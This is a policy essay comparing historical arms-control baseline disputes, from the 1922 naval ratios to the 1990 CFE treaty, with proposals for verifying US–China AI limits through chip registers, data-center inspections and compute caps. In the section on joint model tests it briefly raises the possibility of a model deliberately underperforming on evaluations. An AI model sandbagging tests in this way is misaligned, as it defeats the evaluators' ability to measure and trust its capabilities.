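After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building large fleets. On November 12, 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that all three abandon their battleship programs, scrap some older ships and base the size of their navies on existing strength. He measured strength by the tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and battle cruisers. Under his proposal, the United States and Britain would each have 10 tons for every 6 of Japan's.

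Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Kato, accepted the proposal in principle but wanted slightly more than 60 percent because of his country's geographical position. The governments disagreed mainly about which ships to count, not how many each navy had. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so each navy knew the others' fleets well. Hughes included the work already done on unfinished ships. In a telegram published by the State Department as *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan*, he said that on this basis the ratio was "nearer 10–5 than 10–6," so 10 to 6 was generous.

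Counting unfinished ships could change the ratio considerably. As a made-up example, suppose A has ten finished battleships and B has seven, a ratio of 10 to 7. A also has eight that are half built, and B has none. If each of those counts as half a ship, A has 14 and the ratio becomes 10 to 5, though both ratios come from accurate counts.

The dispute came to center on one battleship, the Mutsu. Hughes's plan let each country keep one recently completed ship of the newest type and listed the Mutsu for scrapping. According to a wire report in Papers Past's *The Naval Ratio*, Hughes had said the ship was only launched, but Japanese newspapers replied that the navy had already commissioned it. By November 30 the delegates had accepted the ratio but were deadlocked over how to define it, according to the naval history site Navy General Board.

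The negotiators got past the deadlock by raising the limits, so they never had to decide whether the Mutsu had been complete on the day of Hughes's speech. Japan kept the Mutsu, the United States finished two more battleships, and Britain got permission to build two new ones. The final treaty therefore allowed five more battleships than Hughes had first proposed, but it kept the ratio.

Without Japan's knowledge, an American codebreaking bureau under Herbert Yardley deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages from the delegations, according to the U.S. Army. A message from late November instructed Japan's delegates to seek 10 to 7, then 10 to 6.5, and as a last resort to accept 10 to 6 in return for a halt to new fortifications in the Pacific. Hughes could therefore hold out for 10 to 6 with little risk that Japan would walk away. The treaty signed in February 1922 contained both the ratio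 and the halt to fortifications. *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (Teaching American History, 1922), an American critique written that April, dismissed the quarrel over the ratio as "a cloud of dust" that hid Japan's real objective. The cables suggest that this was half right, since Tokyo wanted the higher ratio but was prepared to trade it for security in the western Pacific.

The Washington conference is weak evidence that rivals can agree while disputing each other's strength, because they barely disputed it. The private information that mattered was the lowest ratio Japan would accept, and the Americans stole it. The conference is more useful as evidence of what happens after an agreement. The treaty ended the race in battleships, but the powers kept competing in cruisers and other ships that it did not limit. Despite good figures on fleet strength, many Japanese naval officers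 never accepted the 60 percent ratio, and Japan left the treaty system at the end of 1936.

### The missile gap, 1957–61

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. A few weeks later it launched the first satellite on the same type of rocket. American analysts had few sources inside the country and, at first, little other evidence, according to Bird (2013) in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, so they estimated what Soviet factories could produce. In 1958 the intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs within two or three years of deploying its first. This was an estimate of how many it was able to build, not whether it would build them.

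A memo released with the CIA's *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) conceded that the agency did not know exactly how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had. It added that Soviet officials knew how much the Americans wanted the figure and did all they could to withhold it. They did so because an accurate count would have exposed Khrushchev's bluff about Soviet missile strength.

Satellite photographs ended the dispute over the missile gap. Corona, an American program that photographed the Soviet Union from orbit, made its first successful flight in August 1960, which narrowed the range of estimates, according to Day's *Of myths and missiles*. In January 1961 the new defense secretary, Robert McNamara, and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, who had firmly believed in the gap, went through the photographs themselves. The launchers for the Soviet missile were so large that they would have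 been easy to see, but there were none in the pictures, according to the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*. By September the agencies' estimate had fallen to no more than 25 Soviet ICBMs, and the true number was four.

The correction did not help bring about a limit on missiles. The United States went on to build a force of 1,054 ICBM launchers, although its leaders now knew they were well ahead. In October 1961, Gilpatric publicly announced the American advantage and exposed Khrushchev's bluff, which historians often list among Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba a year later. The Soviet Union then built up its own force and overtook the United States in launchers. The scare helped establish patterns in the arms race that outlasted it, according to RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021).

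The two governments were nowhere near a deal on missile numbers at the time, so we can't conclude from this episode that a mistaken estimate prevented one. It does give some reason to doubt that accurate figures slow an arms race. The leading state kept building after it learned that it was far ahead, and its rival hurried to catch up once it realized that the leader knew. The lasting contribution to arms control was reconnaissance photography, which let each side count the other's launchers without asking permission and so check whether it was keeping to a limit.

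### Limits on what satellites could see

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969. According to the National Security Archive, satellite photographs showed launch sites and the number and type of launchers in them. The photographs could not show how many spare missiles were in storage or how many warheads a missile carried. The negotiators therefore limited launchers (silos in the ground and missile tubes in submarines).

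The first agreements, in 1972, paired a permanent treaty on missile defenses with a five-year freeze on offensive launchers. The American and Soviet governments had settled on that combination only in May 1971, according to Nazarkin (2021). The freeze barred both sides from starting new ICBM silos but gave no figure for the silos the Soviet Union already had. American officials put them at 1,618. Soviet negotiators used American numbers for Soviet forces throughout the talks, partly because their military did not want to share such figures even with Soviet diplomats.

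Submarines were harder to count because many were still under construction. The Soviet side claimed more than American analysts could find, and it had reason to, since a freeze would let it keep whatever number it declared. The negotiators agreed that above 740 launchers, each new Soviet submarine missile had to replace an older missile, but they did not resolve how many submarines the Soviets had.

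SALT II, signed in June 1979, set equal ceilings for both sides, which made the starting figures more important. The treaty came with an agreed data base of what each country possessed on November 1, 1978 (reproduced in Federation of American Scientists, 1979).

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 950 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 |
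| Total | 2,284 | 2,504 |

SALT II's first ceiling of 2,400 strategic launchers required the Soviet Union to give up 104 and allowed the United States to add 116. The Soviet government therefore had a reason to understate its holdings, since each launcher it concealed was one fewer to dismantle. American negotiators could check the Soviet figures against their own photographs, so the Soviet declaration mostly confirmed what they knew. It was still useful because the Soviet government had signed the figures and would have to explain any later discrepancy. The two sides also agreed to update the figures at regular meetings of a joint commission.

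A photograph of a closed silo doesn't show what is inside, so the treaty relied on counting rules. If a launcher had ever contained or launched an ICBM, it counted as an ICBM launcher, and so did every other launcher of the same type, apart from those used for tests and training. Similarly, at two Soviet missile fields, silos for single-warhead missiles looked like silos for multiple-warhead missiles, so all of them counted as multiple-warhead silos. The rule deliberately overcounted, to the disadvantage of the side that had made its launchers hard to tell apart. This gave both countries a reason to build weapons that were easier to distinguish. The parties also wrote down exceptions, such as 177 disused American launchers for Atlas and Titan I missiles.

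Counting rules could not settle every dispute. The Soviet Backfire bomber could reach the United States in some conditions, and the two governments never agreed on whether it counted toward the SALT II ceiling. Instead, two days before the signing, Brezhnev handed Carter a written statement confirming that the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 a year. Carter replied that the United States regarded this commitment as essential to the treaty.

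SALT II did not fail because of disputed numbers. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979 and the United States never ratified the treaty, though both governments said they would observe it, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. Ronald Reagan abandoned that policy in May 1986, accusing the Soviet Union of violations. Limits on launchers had meanwhile left both sides free to put more warheads on each missile, up to the maximum SALT II set for each type.

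### The missing 150,000 troops

The talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions began in Vienna in October 1973. They covered the troops of the American-led NATO alliance and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact in West Germany, East Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Low Countries. NATO proposed that each alliance reduce its ground troops there to about 700,000, and calculated that the Pact would have to cut far more troops than NATO to reach that level.

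The Western figures were less reliable than NATO's confidence suggested. In July 1973, three months before the talks opened, two of Henry Kissinger's staff warned him in a memo that the data behind the American proposals were "turning to jelly." The CIA had just raised its estimate of Soviet ground troops in the area by at least 70,000, from 390,000 to about 460,000. Under one American plan, this raised the required Soviet cut from 83,000 to 153,000, which the staff considered a ridiculous offer. The memo appears in *MBFR, September 1973–January 1977*, a chapter of the State Department's published records. In May 1974, CIA and military analysts raised their estimate of Soviet tanks in the area by about 500 because more divisions had received extra tanks than they had assumed, according to the CIA (1974).

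The Warsaw Pact gave no figures of its own until June 1976. In *Negotiating European Security*, Brady (1981) describes how far apart the two sides were.

| | Western estimate | Eastern figures |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw Pact ground troops, January 1976 | More than 960,000 | 805,000 |
| Cut needed to reach 700,000 | More than 260,000 | 105,000 |

NATO had about 791,000 ground troops by its own count and would have had to cut 91,000. The Eastern figures put the two alliances nearly level, with similar cuts to make, but on the Western figures the Pact had to remove almost three times as many men as NATO. The discrepancy was still about 150,000 after the data were updated in 1980.

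The Warsaw Pact at first proposed that each side cut about 17 percent. By its own count, these cuts would have left the two alliances within about 12,000 men of each other, but by the Western count the Pact would have kept about 140,000 more men than NATO.

Brady thinks that different counting rules may explain the discrepancy. The West counted everyone in army uniform as ground troops, while the East counted everyone who did a job that ground troops normally do. Western negotiators asked for figures on individual divisions to find where the counts diverged. Eastern negotiators refused, saying that the West was using the dispute to learn how their forces were organized and could not promise that more detailed figures would settle it.

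In June 1978 the Warsaw Pact accepted the common ceiling of 700,000 men, but only if its own data were used to count its troops. If the West had agreed and the Western estimate was right, the Pact would have removed 105,000 men and still had about 855,000, against NATO's 700,000.

An equal ceiling on troops should not need an agreed starting total if inspectors can check compliance, but at the Vienna talks nobody could count the men. *MBFR Options* (Hill, 1983), a secret paper for the White House, explains that American intelligence had "no direct means" of counting them. Analysts counted units and estimated how full they were. They were highly confident that they would notice a large combat unit withdrawing, but had low confidence that they would promptly notice an excess of several tens of thousands of men spread across existing units. About a quarter of the Pact's ground troops did not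 belong to combat units. These some 240,000 men outnumbered the troops in dispute. The West wanted agreement on the starting total because it could watch divisions leave and subtract them, but could not measure what remained.

### Whether the figures were the real obstacle

British ministers told Parliament in December 1985 that agreeing on data in advance had for many years been "the principal stumbling block" in the talks (Hansard, 1985). The arithmetic supports this view, since each side could use its own figures to defend a refusal.

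Others see the dispute as cover for a lack of interest in any deal. Brady notes that neither alliance arrived with a strategy for reaching one. The Nixon administration wanted an argument against Senator Mike Mansfield, who was pressing for American troops to come home from Europe, and the talks let it reply that it needed the troops as bargaining chips. The Soviet Union agreed to the talks in exchange for Western attendance at a conference on European security, which it wanted much more. In a paper ten years later, Hill was still weighing each option partly by its effect on Congress and West German opinion. Dean, explaining why the talks failed, blames NATO for trying to solve its military problems by getting the Pact to make larger cuts. Bluth, using East German military archives, finds that the East was trying to preserve its advantages while restraining West Germany's army.

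The best test of whether disputed numbers were blocking agreement came in December 1985, when NATO dropped its demand that the two sides agree on troop numbers first. It offered to start with a withdrawal of 5,000 American and 11,500 Soviet troops, followed by a three-year promise by both alliances not to increase their forces. Inspectors would work out the force levels afterwards. Some had argued for this approach for years, and the Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets and US -- edging closer to an agreement at Vienna* proposed settling the dispute by inspecting arbitrarily chosen Pact units. The American government pointed out in May 1986 that the East had long insisted that progress depended on the West giving up this demand (Reagan Library, 1986). The talks still ended without an agreement on February 2, 1989 (Hansard, 1989).

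This result favors the second reading but does not prove it. NATO had stopped demanding figures and instead demanded intrusive inspections, which would have revealed the same figures, so a government with something to hide would have objected to both. It is likely that the discrepancy was a real obstacle to the deal NATO wanted, and that neither side wanted any deal enough to look hard for one that avoided the issue.

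### How the 1990 treaty got past the dispute

The Soviet Union changed its position on secrecy before it changed its figures. In July 1988 the Soviet defense minister, Dmitry Yazov, told his Warsaw Pact colleagues that they would have to publish accurate data. He said the West already knew their strength to within about 10,000 men and 1,000 tanks. If the Pact declared too little, Western intelligence would notice, and if it declared too much, inspectors would find out on the spot (Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting*, 1988). Yazov supported openness only because he had concluded that lying no longer worked.

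Even after the Warsaw Pact published its data in January 1989, the two sides' figures still differed widely. The Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* gives the numbers for tanks.

| | Warsaw Pact tanks | NATO tanks |
|---|---|---|
| NATO's count | 51,500 | 16,424 |
| Warsaw Pact's count | 59,470 | 30,690 |

The Warsaw Pact declared more tanks of its own than NATO had estimated, but its figure for NATO's tanks was nearly twice what NATO had declared. Much of the disagreement came from definitions, which each alliance had chosen to suit its case. NATO counted only main battle tanks while the Pact included lighter ones, and NATO's report had left out weapons in storage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority*. For artillery, NATO counted guns from 100 millimeters up and the Pact from 75, and NATO had many more guns than the Pact between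 those calibers.

New talks opened in March 1989, with both sides determined not to repeat the failure of the earlier Vienna talks. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had said in January that "figures should not become an obstacle to politics." NATO also no longer wanted to agree on a baseline first, and preferred to settle the limits and how to verify them. By that summer the two sides had agreed in outline to reduce to equal levels somewhat below NATO's holdings, although they had not yet agreed on how much equipment either of them had.

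The members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in November 1990, 20 months after talks began. It limited five kinds of weapon and left troop numbers to a later agreement. Each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals, and the treaty named the models that counted as tanks. Every state declared its holdings unit by unit when it signed. After the treaty took effect, inspectors had 120 days to check those declarations at sites of their choice. The parties had to destroy their surplus under inspection within 40 months of the treaty taking effect, and a second round of checks followed. This postponed the dispute over data until after the signing, when a false figure could be discovered and would have consequences.

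The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe did not remove the incentive to cheat. Before the signing, the Heritage Foundation's *Moscow Arms for Arms Control*, which was critical of the negotiations, reported that Moscow appeared to have moved large numbers of tanks east of the Urals, where the treaty's limits would not apply. After the signing, the Soviet Union claimed that the treaty did not cover some of its units. No other party accepted this, and the dispute delayed American ratification until Moscow gave way in 1991.

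It is hard to say how much credit the treaty's design deserves. The Soviet Union was already cutting its army by 500,000 men and withdrawing tank divisions from Eastern Europe, and the Warsaw Pact was falling apart by the time of the signing. A government that wants to disarm will tolerate inspectors it would otherwise refuse. But counting equipment instead of soldiers solved a problem that goodwill could not, because no inspector could have counted the Pact's troops reliably.

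### Which of these conditions hold for AI

Negotiators have managed without agreed numbers when they limited things that a rival could count, set the limit as a final level, and defined the doubtful cases in advance. AI chips partly meet these conditions. They are physical objects with published specifications, and a treaty could list chip models as the 1990 treaty listed tank models. But owners can move and store chips, as they can tanks but not silos. Much like the tanks beyond the Urals, the Nvidia chips waiting in Hong Kong are just outside the line where a count would start. A satellite picture also reveals less about the contents of a data center than about those of a silo, which holds at most one missile.

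Negotiating limits on model capability would be closer to the Vienna talks. A rival cannot directly measure an internal model, and it cannot watch capability being reduced as it could watch a division leave. Testers would have to infer capability from indirect signs, and the choice of benchmarks would give each side as much room to shift the estimate as the two alliances had in choosing whether to count troops by uniform or by job.

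A larger difference is how fast the numbers change. The SALT II figures were seven and a half months old when the treaty was signed. In that time, the number of Soviet launchers for missiles with several warheads rose from 704 to 752, or about 7 percent, and the parties simply attached updated statements. If a country's AI computing power triples every year, it about doubles in the same period. Negotiators at the Washington Naval Conference also faced changing numbers, because some battleships were half-built, but they were dealing with a few dozen hulls that took years to finish.

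Political interest in an agreement is also missing so far. Hughes persuaded the other powers partly because the United States, then the leading naval builder, offered to scrap the most tonnage. Washington now wants to keep its lead, and neither government has proposed a limit. In that respect the 2026 dialogue looks more like the opening of the Vienna talks, which both sides joined mainly for reasons other than reaching an agreement. A dispute over the size of the gap would give either government a respectable excuse for delay.

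Yazov recommended accurate figures because he thought the other side already had them. That reason for honesty is also missing with AI, since nothing suggests that either government believes the other already knows what its laboratories have.

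## Whether a deal can verify the baseline or do without one

Governments could limit battleships and missile silos because each side could count the other's from outside. When weapons can't be counted that way, a government can let its rival inspect them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, asked why governments so seldom do this, even though arming cost the world about $2.7 trillion in 2016. Their answer is the transparency-security trade-off, in which an inspection thorough enough to prove that a state is keeping a deal may also reveal things that the inspecting side could use against it.

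### The transparency-security trade-off

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm in secret, and another wants to prevent this without a war or an arms race. A deal requires monitoring that is good enough to deter the monitored state from cheating, but that doesn't reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better by breaking the deal and exploiting what it had learned.

These requirements can conflict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A inspects B under a deal that gives A 0.55 of the prize and B 0.45. If B cheats, it gets 0.7 undetected and 0.2 if caught. B will comply as long as the chance of detection is at least 50 percent, because at 50 percent its expected share from cheating is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45, the same as from complying. A will comply as long as it expects no more than 0.55 from breaking the deal.

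| What A can examine | Chance that A detects cheating | What A could get by breaking the deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures | 20% | 0.45 | B cheats |
| Chips in B's data centers | 60% | 0.50 | Both comply |
| B's models and code | 90% | 0.65 | A breaks the deal |

If a look at B's chips raised A's prospects to 0.6, no level of inspection in the table would work.

Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat and however slowly the other side could respond. With perfect monitoring, a state that discovers cheating is no worse off than it would be without a deal. The obstacle is that the inspecting state cannot promise not to use what else it learns. Private information and commitment problems then make each other worse, because B hides things for fear of how A will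 use them, and A cannot trust B while it hides things.

Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive United Nations inspections. The security office that had concealed the programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it would have exposed how he was protected. The United States was backing attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

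Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of land and air forces because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material were. That would have cast doubt on its promise to defend France.

The trade-off between verification and secrecy eased during the 1980s talks on intermediate-range missiles. The United States first demanded inspections of any site at any time, then concluded that it could not accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and industrial processes. The two governments later agreed on narrower inspections, including the use of a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

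Governments took the trade-off seriously in these cases, but it is harder to show that this decided the outcome. At the Vienna talks, the Warsaw Pact also cited secrecy when it refused to itemize its troops, but it had other reasons to avoid a deal.

### Why AI is a hard case

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be severe when the item to be limited is small, quick to produce or hard to distinguish from civilian goods, and when other secrets are kept in the same place. They expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons, and a frontier model is much more like a cyber weapon. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. An inspector who copied the weights would have the model itself, which is not true of an inspector who examines a missile. Even testing a model can leak information, since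 a rival could use the answers to train its own model by distillation.

These models also have mostly civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma for governments, which want to curb costly military competition without limiting valuable civilian uses of the same technology.

Data centers are easier to inspect than models because chips are commercial products with published specifications. Coe and Vaynman think inspections threaten a state less when civilian companies run the sites and few military secrets are there. But Barnett expects governments to resist opening military data centers. A commercial data center may also hold a developer's model weights and its customers' data.

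Verifying that a capability has gone is harder still. Under the 1990 treaty, governments destroyed surplus tanks in front of inspectors. But according to Barnett, nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted a model, because ordinary training spreads copies across many chips and saves many intermediate versions. If a baseline showed that one side already had a model above an agreed limit, inspectors might be able to restrict its use but could not confirm that the developer had deleted it.

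### Four ways to check the starting position

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit whose researchers have drafted a treaty to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Two other researchers there, Scher and Thiergart, wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), the broadest survey of how Washington and Beijing could check on each other. They assume that both governments badly want an agreement, but note that Washington might not need one if it could keep its lead through export controls and strong security, since it could then regulate frontier AI at home. A government that is confident of its lead therefore has less reason to accept verification.

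| Method | Number it supplies | What the rival learns | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint tests of models | Scores on agreed tests | What the best declared models can do | Basic versions close, but perhaps not secure against states |
| Inspection of declared data centers | Chips at each site | Where the sites are and how large | Usable now |
| Chip register | Total chip stock | Who owns the chips | Partial records exist |
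| Chips that report their own use | Compute used in each training run | As little as whether a run broke a rule | Prototypes |

Joint tests would come closest to measuring what the two governments dispute. Scher and Thiergart see three difficulties: confirming that the tester has the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and designing tests that measure what matters. They suggest running the test in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that neither side can look inside and that runs only code both have approved. Nvidia's chips already offer a version of this, but it may not withstand an attack by a well-funded government.

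The two sides could still dispute whether the developer had a stronger model elsewhere, whether the model had performed badly on purpose, and how much weight each test deserved. Coe and Vaynman point out that a neutral tester that reported only the result would in principle avoid the trade-off. But both governments would have to believe the tester was impartial and the other side's spies had not penetrated it. The assessors now working inside American laboratories are too close to one side for that role.

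Counting chips at declared sites is the most mature method. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that the chips stay there. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), written with American export controls in mind, rates on-site inspection as established but invasive, and video inspection as relatively established and invasive only during setup.

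The main dispute would be over undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that outsiders can reliably find sites with about 10,000 H100 equivalents or more. A site that size draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling plant looks too large for the building. At 1,000 H100 equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100 equivalents fit in a 12-meter container. The threshold rests on one open study, in which software that searched satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and none below. They concede that a government that tried might be able to hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents.

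A hidden site matters less for a baseline than for a ban. A secret Chinese site with 100,000 H100 equivalents would add about 5 percent to China's estimated stock of 1.9 million, well within the current margin of error. But Barnett says training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, so one such site could break a ban on training.

A chip register would begin with a census. Aarne and Petrie suggest compiling it from chip makers' records and government registries, then inspecting entries at random. This would take few inspections: if 1 percent of the entries were false, checking 300 would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry. But the inspections would cover only chips on the list. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined search might still leave about a million of the world's AI chips unaccounted for, a number equal to more than half of China's estimated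 stock. New chips are easier to track than old ones because a few companies dominate the supply chain, so a register would become more accurate over time, except for chips that China makes for itself. Barnett warns that governments expecting a treaty may stockpile chips beforehand.

The most ambitious proposal is to put a secure processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that reveals or reacts to tampering. Aarne and Petrie call these devices flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. The processor could prove that a training run stayed below an agreed size without disclosing anything else about it, much as the sensor at the missile factory identified only the banned type. It could also block a forbidden job. If neither side trusted the other's engineers, each could supply one of two processors, and the device would stop working whenever their outputs differed.

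Chip monitoring technology is not ready. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips, but they thought most of the methods in their survey needed years of research. Barnett wrote in 2026 that chip monitoring still had to advance beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states.

Simpler devices may come sooner. A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from trusted servers, since a distant chip takes longer to reply. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* calls this method novel but not invasive. Scher and Thiergart say a thief who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location. They also think it would be fairly easy to slow the connections between small groups of chips, so that the groups could still serve users but not train a large model together.

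None of these devices could establish a baseline of capability. A monitoring processor can record only what a chip has done since the processor was installed, so it would provide no information about a model trained a year earlier. The hardware is more useful for checking whether the two sides keep to agreed limits, which is a reason to look for limits that do not require a baseline.

### Caps on training compute

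A cap on training compute bans training runs that use more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations. Like a cap on chip stocks, it does not require the states to agree on the size of the lead. Barnett's version would also move all large chip clusters into monitored data centers, track new chips, and restrict research that makes training more efficient. Companies could keep running the models they already have.

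Inspectors would need to know what every large cluster was doing, but they would not need to see a model. How hard that is depends on the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals, with caps from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision often used in training. If the chips at a hidden site ran at a third of that speed, the site would reach each cap in the time shown.

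| Cap (operations) | 10,000 H100 equivalents | 100,000 H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 3.5 days | 8 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 5 weeks | 3.5 days |
| 10²⁷ | 9.5 years | 11 months |

A high cap is easier to verify because only a very large site could break it in a reasonable time. A lower cap would also cover weaker models, but inspectors would have to find sites that satellites miss.

Any cap also weakens as training methods improve. According to estimates that Barnett cites, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that now needs ten times the permitted compute would fit under the cap in about two years at the slower rate, and in less than seven months at the faster one. The parties would have to keep lowering the cap or restrict research, which is much harder to inspect than chips.

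Aarne and Petrie are less worried, because better methods also help developers with more compute, who can use their stronger models to build defenses. They think the parties could renegotiate technical thresholds as they learn more. Their argument will be less reassuring to the country with less compute.

### Counting rules

A counting rule replaces a disputed number with one that outsiders can observe, as Cold War treaties did for missile silos. For data centers, that number might be electrical power. Suppose the parties agreed to count one H100 equivalent for every kilowatt of computing equipment, roughly the ratio Koopmanschap and Barten use. Huawei's 170-megawatt site in Inner Mongolia would count as 170,000 H100 equivalents, about twice Epoch AI's estimate of what is there. China could accept the higher number or let inspectors in to prove a lower one.

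A rule that counts each kilowatt of a site's power as one H100 equivalent would spare the parties from agreeing on how much compute each side has, but it would favor the side with more efficient chips. A site full of the latest Nvidia chips may provide more than one H100 equivalent per kilowatt, so the rule would undercount American sites and overcount Chinese ones. Chinese negotiators would presumably ask for a different ratio, and the dispute over relative strength would continue in the negotiation over that ratio.

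### Short and renewable terms

Governments that cannot agree on the lead could sign for a short period and review the terms later. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers how NATO members and China might end an agreement that capped training compute, and assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The design depends partly on that assumption, because if the gap were larger, and the leader cared most about the risks, the parties could use exit conditions that tracked the danger more closely but were harder to verify.

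Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties had accepted none by the end, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A state could withdraw because of extraordinary events with four months' notice. That is the shortest time anyone has taken so far to build a data center for frontier models, and it is meant to give members time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. Finke found that none of the earlier treaties surveyed set conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mainly regulated how a dissatisfied member could leave. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has many precedents, but developers who expect a pause to lapse could spend its last months preparing to race.

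*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason to think five years may be too long without stronger inspections. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause in which the follower is six months behind. If the leader pauses and the follower secretly continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. This is longer than the original gap because the follower learns much of what it needs from the leader's work, and there is less to learn as it gets closer. But in the model both sides' computing power doubles every six months, even during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later catches up faster.

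The leader then has less time to notice and restart its own program, so monitoring must be more intensive. In Gan's example, each side gets a payoff of 2.5 from cooperating, 1.0 from racing and 3.2 from cheating undetected. A state that would otherwise race gains 1.5 from the agreement, so it will reject monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than that.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring cost that deters cheating |
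|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

The cost of monitoring passes 1.5 after 18.9 months, and the agreement is then no longer worth it. If monitoring were half as expensive, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if it were twice as expensive, no agreement would work. Gan presents these values as an illustration and leaves out the damage that transparency might do to a state's security, so a real agreement might not last as long. The conclusion that inspections must tighten as chips accumulate is more reliable than the dates.

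The agreement in Gan's example holds only while the follower needs at least 6.9 months to catch up. If one government thought the follower needed six months and the other thought it needed twelve, they would disagree about whether the pause was safe.

Annual renewal would let the parties update their estimates, but it would also reopen the dispute every year. A country that was gaining ground might put off concessions until the next renewal.

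### Terms that depend on a later measurement

A contingent clause lets the parties sign now and makes some of the terms depend on a later measurement. Parties that disagree about the lead can both accept such a clause, because each expects the measurement to confirm its own estimate.

Suppose A would win 0.8 of the prize by racing if its lead is large and 0.5 if it is small. Each side would also lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by racing. A puts the chance that its lead is large at 90 percent, and B puts it at 10 percent. A expects 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.67 from racing, so it will accept no less. B expects A to win 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.53. B will let A have up to 0.63 to avoid its own loss of 0.1 from racing, so no fixed split satisfies both.

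Now suppose they agree to a joint test after a year. If it shows a large lead, A gets 0.8, which might mean a limit of four American chips for every Chinese one. If it shows a small lead, A gets 0.5, which would mean equal limits.

| | Share that this side expects A to get | This side's requirement | Accepts the clause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.77 | At least 0.67 | Yes |
| B | 0.53 | At most 0.63 | Yes |

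Each side expects to do 0.1 better under the deal than by racing, although neither has changed its estimate. The test need not be very accurate. If it were wrong 20 percent of the time, A would expect 0.72 and B would expect to concede 0.58, so both would still sign. They would refuse only if the error rate were above about 42 percent.

But a clause like this works only if both sides honor the result. If A's lead were large and the test wrongly showed a small one, A would get 0.5 when it could expect 0.7 from racing, so it would want to leave the deal. The commitment problem remains, and a less accurate test would make it worse.

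Both sides would also try to influence a test that could move 0.3 of the prize. This clause rewards strength, so each would have a reason to submit its best model instead of hiding it, but also to train on likely test questions and speed up development before the test. Testing only models that existed on the day of signing would remove the reason to speed up, if company records could prove when the developers finished them.

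Finke's proposal is similar in that the parties would accept a cap before settling the conditions for relaxing it. But it postpones deciding when AI development is safe enough to resume, and neither side's share depends on the size of the lead.

### Whether a cap freezes the leader's advantage

A cap on training compute can preserve a lead without mentioning it. Suppose A's largest training run used 8 units of compute and B's used 2. With a cap of 1, A keeps a model that B isn't allowed enough compute to match, and A may also have more chips to run it on. With a cap of 8, B can catch up while A can't train anything larger. With a cap of 20, both can keep scaling up for now, and A may still reach the limit well before B. The cap therefore helps determine which side gains, and the size of the lead determines how much. Better figures would not remove the sense of unfairness, any more than they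 did for Japan's navy after 1922.

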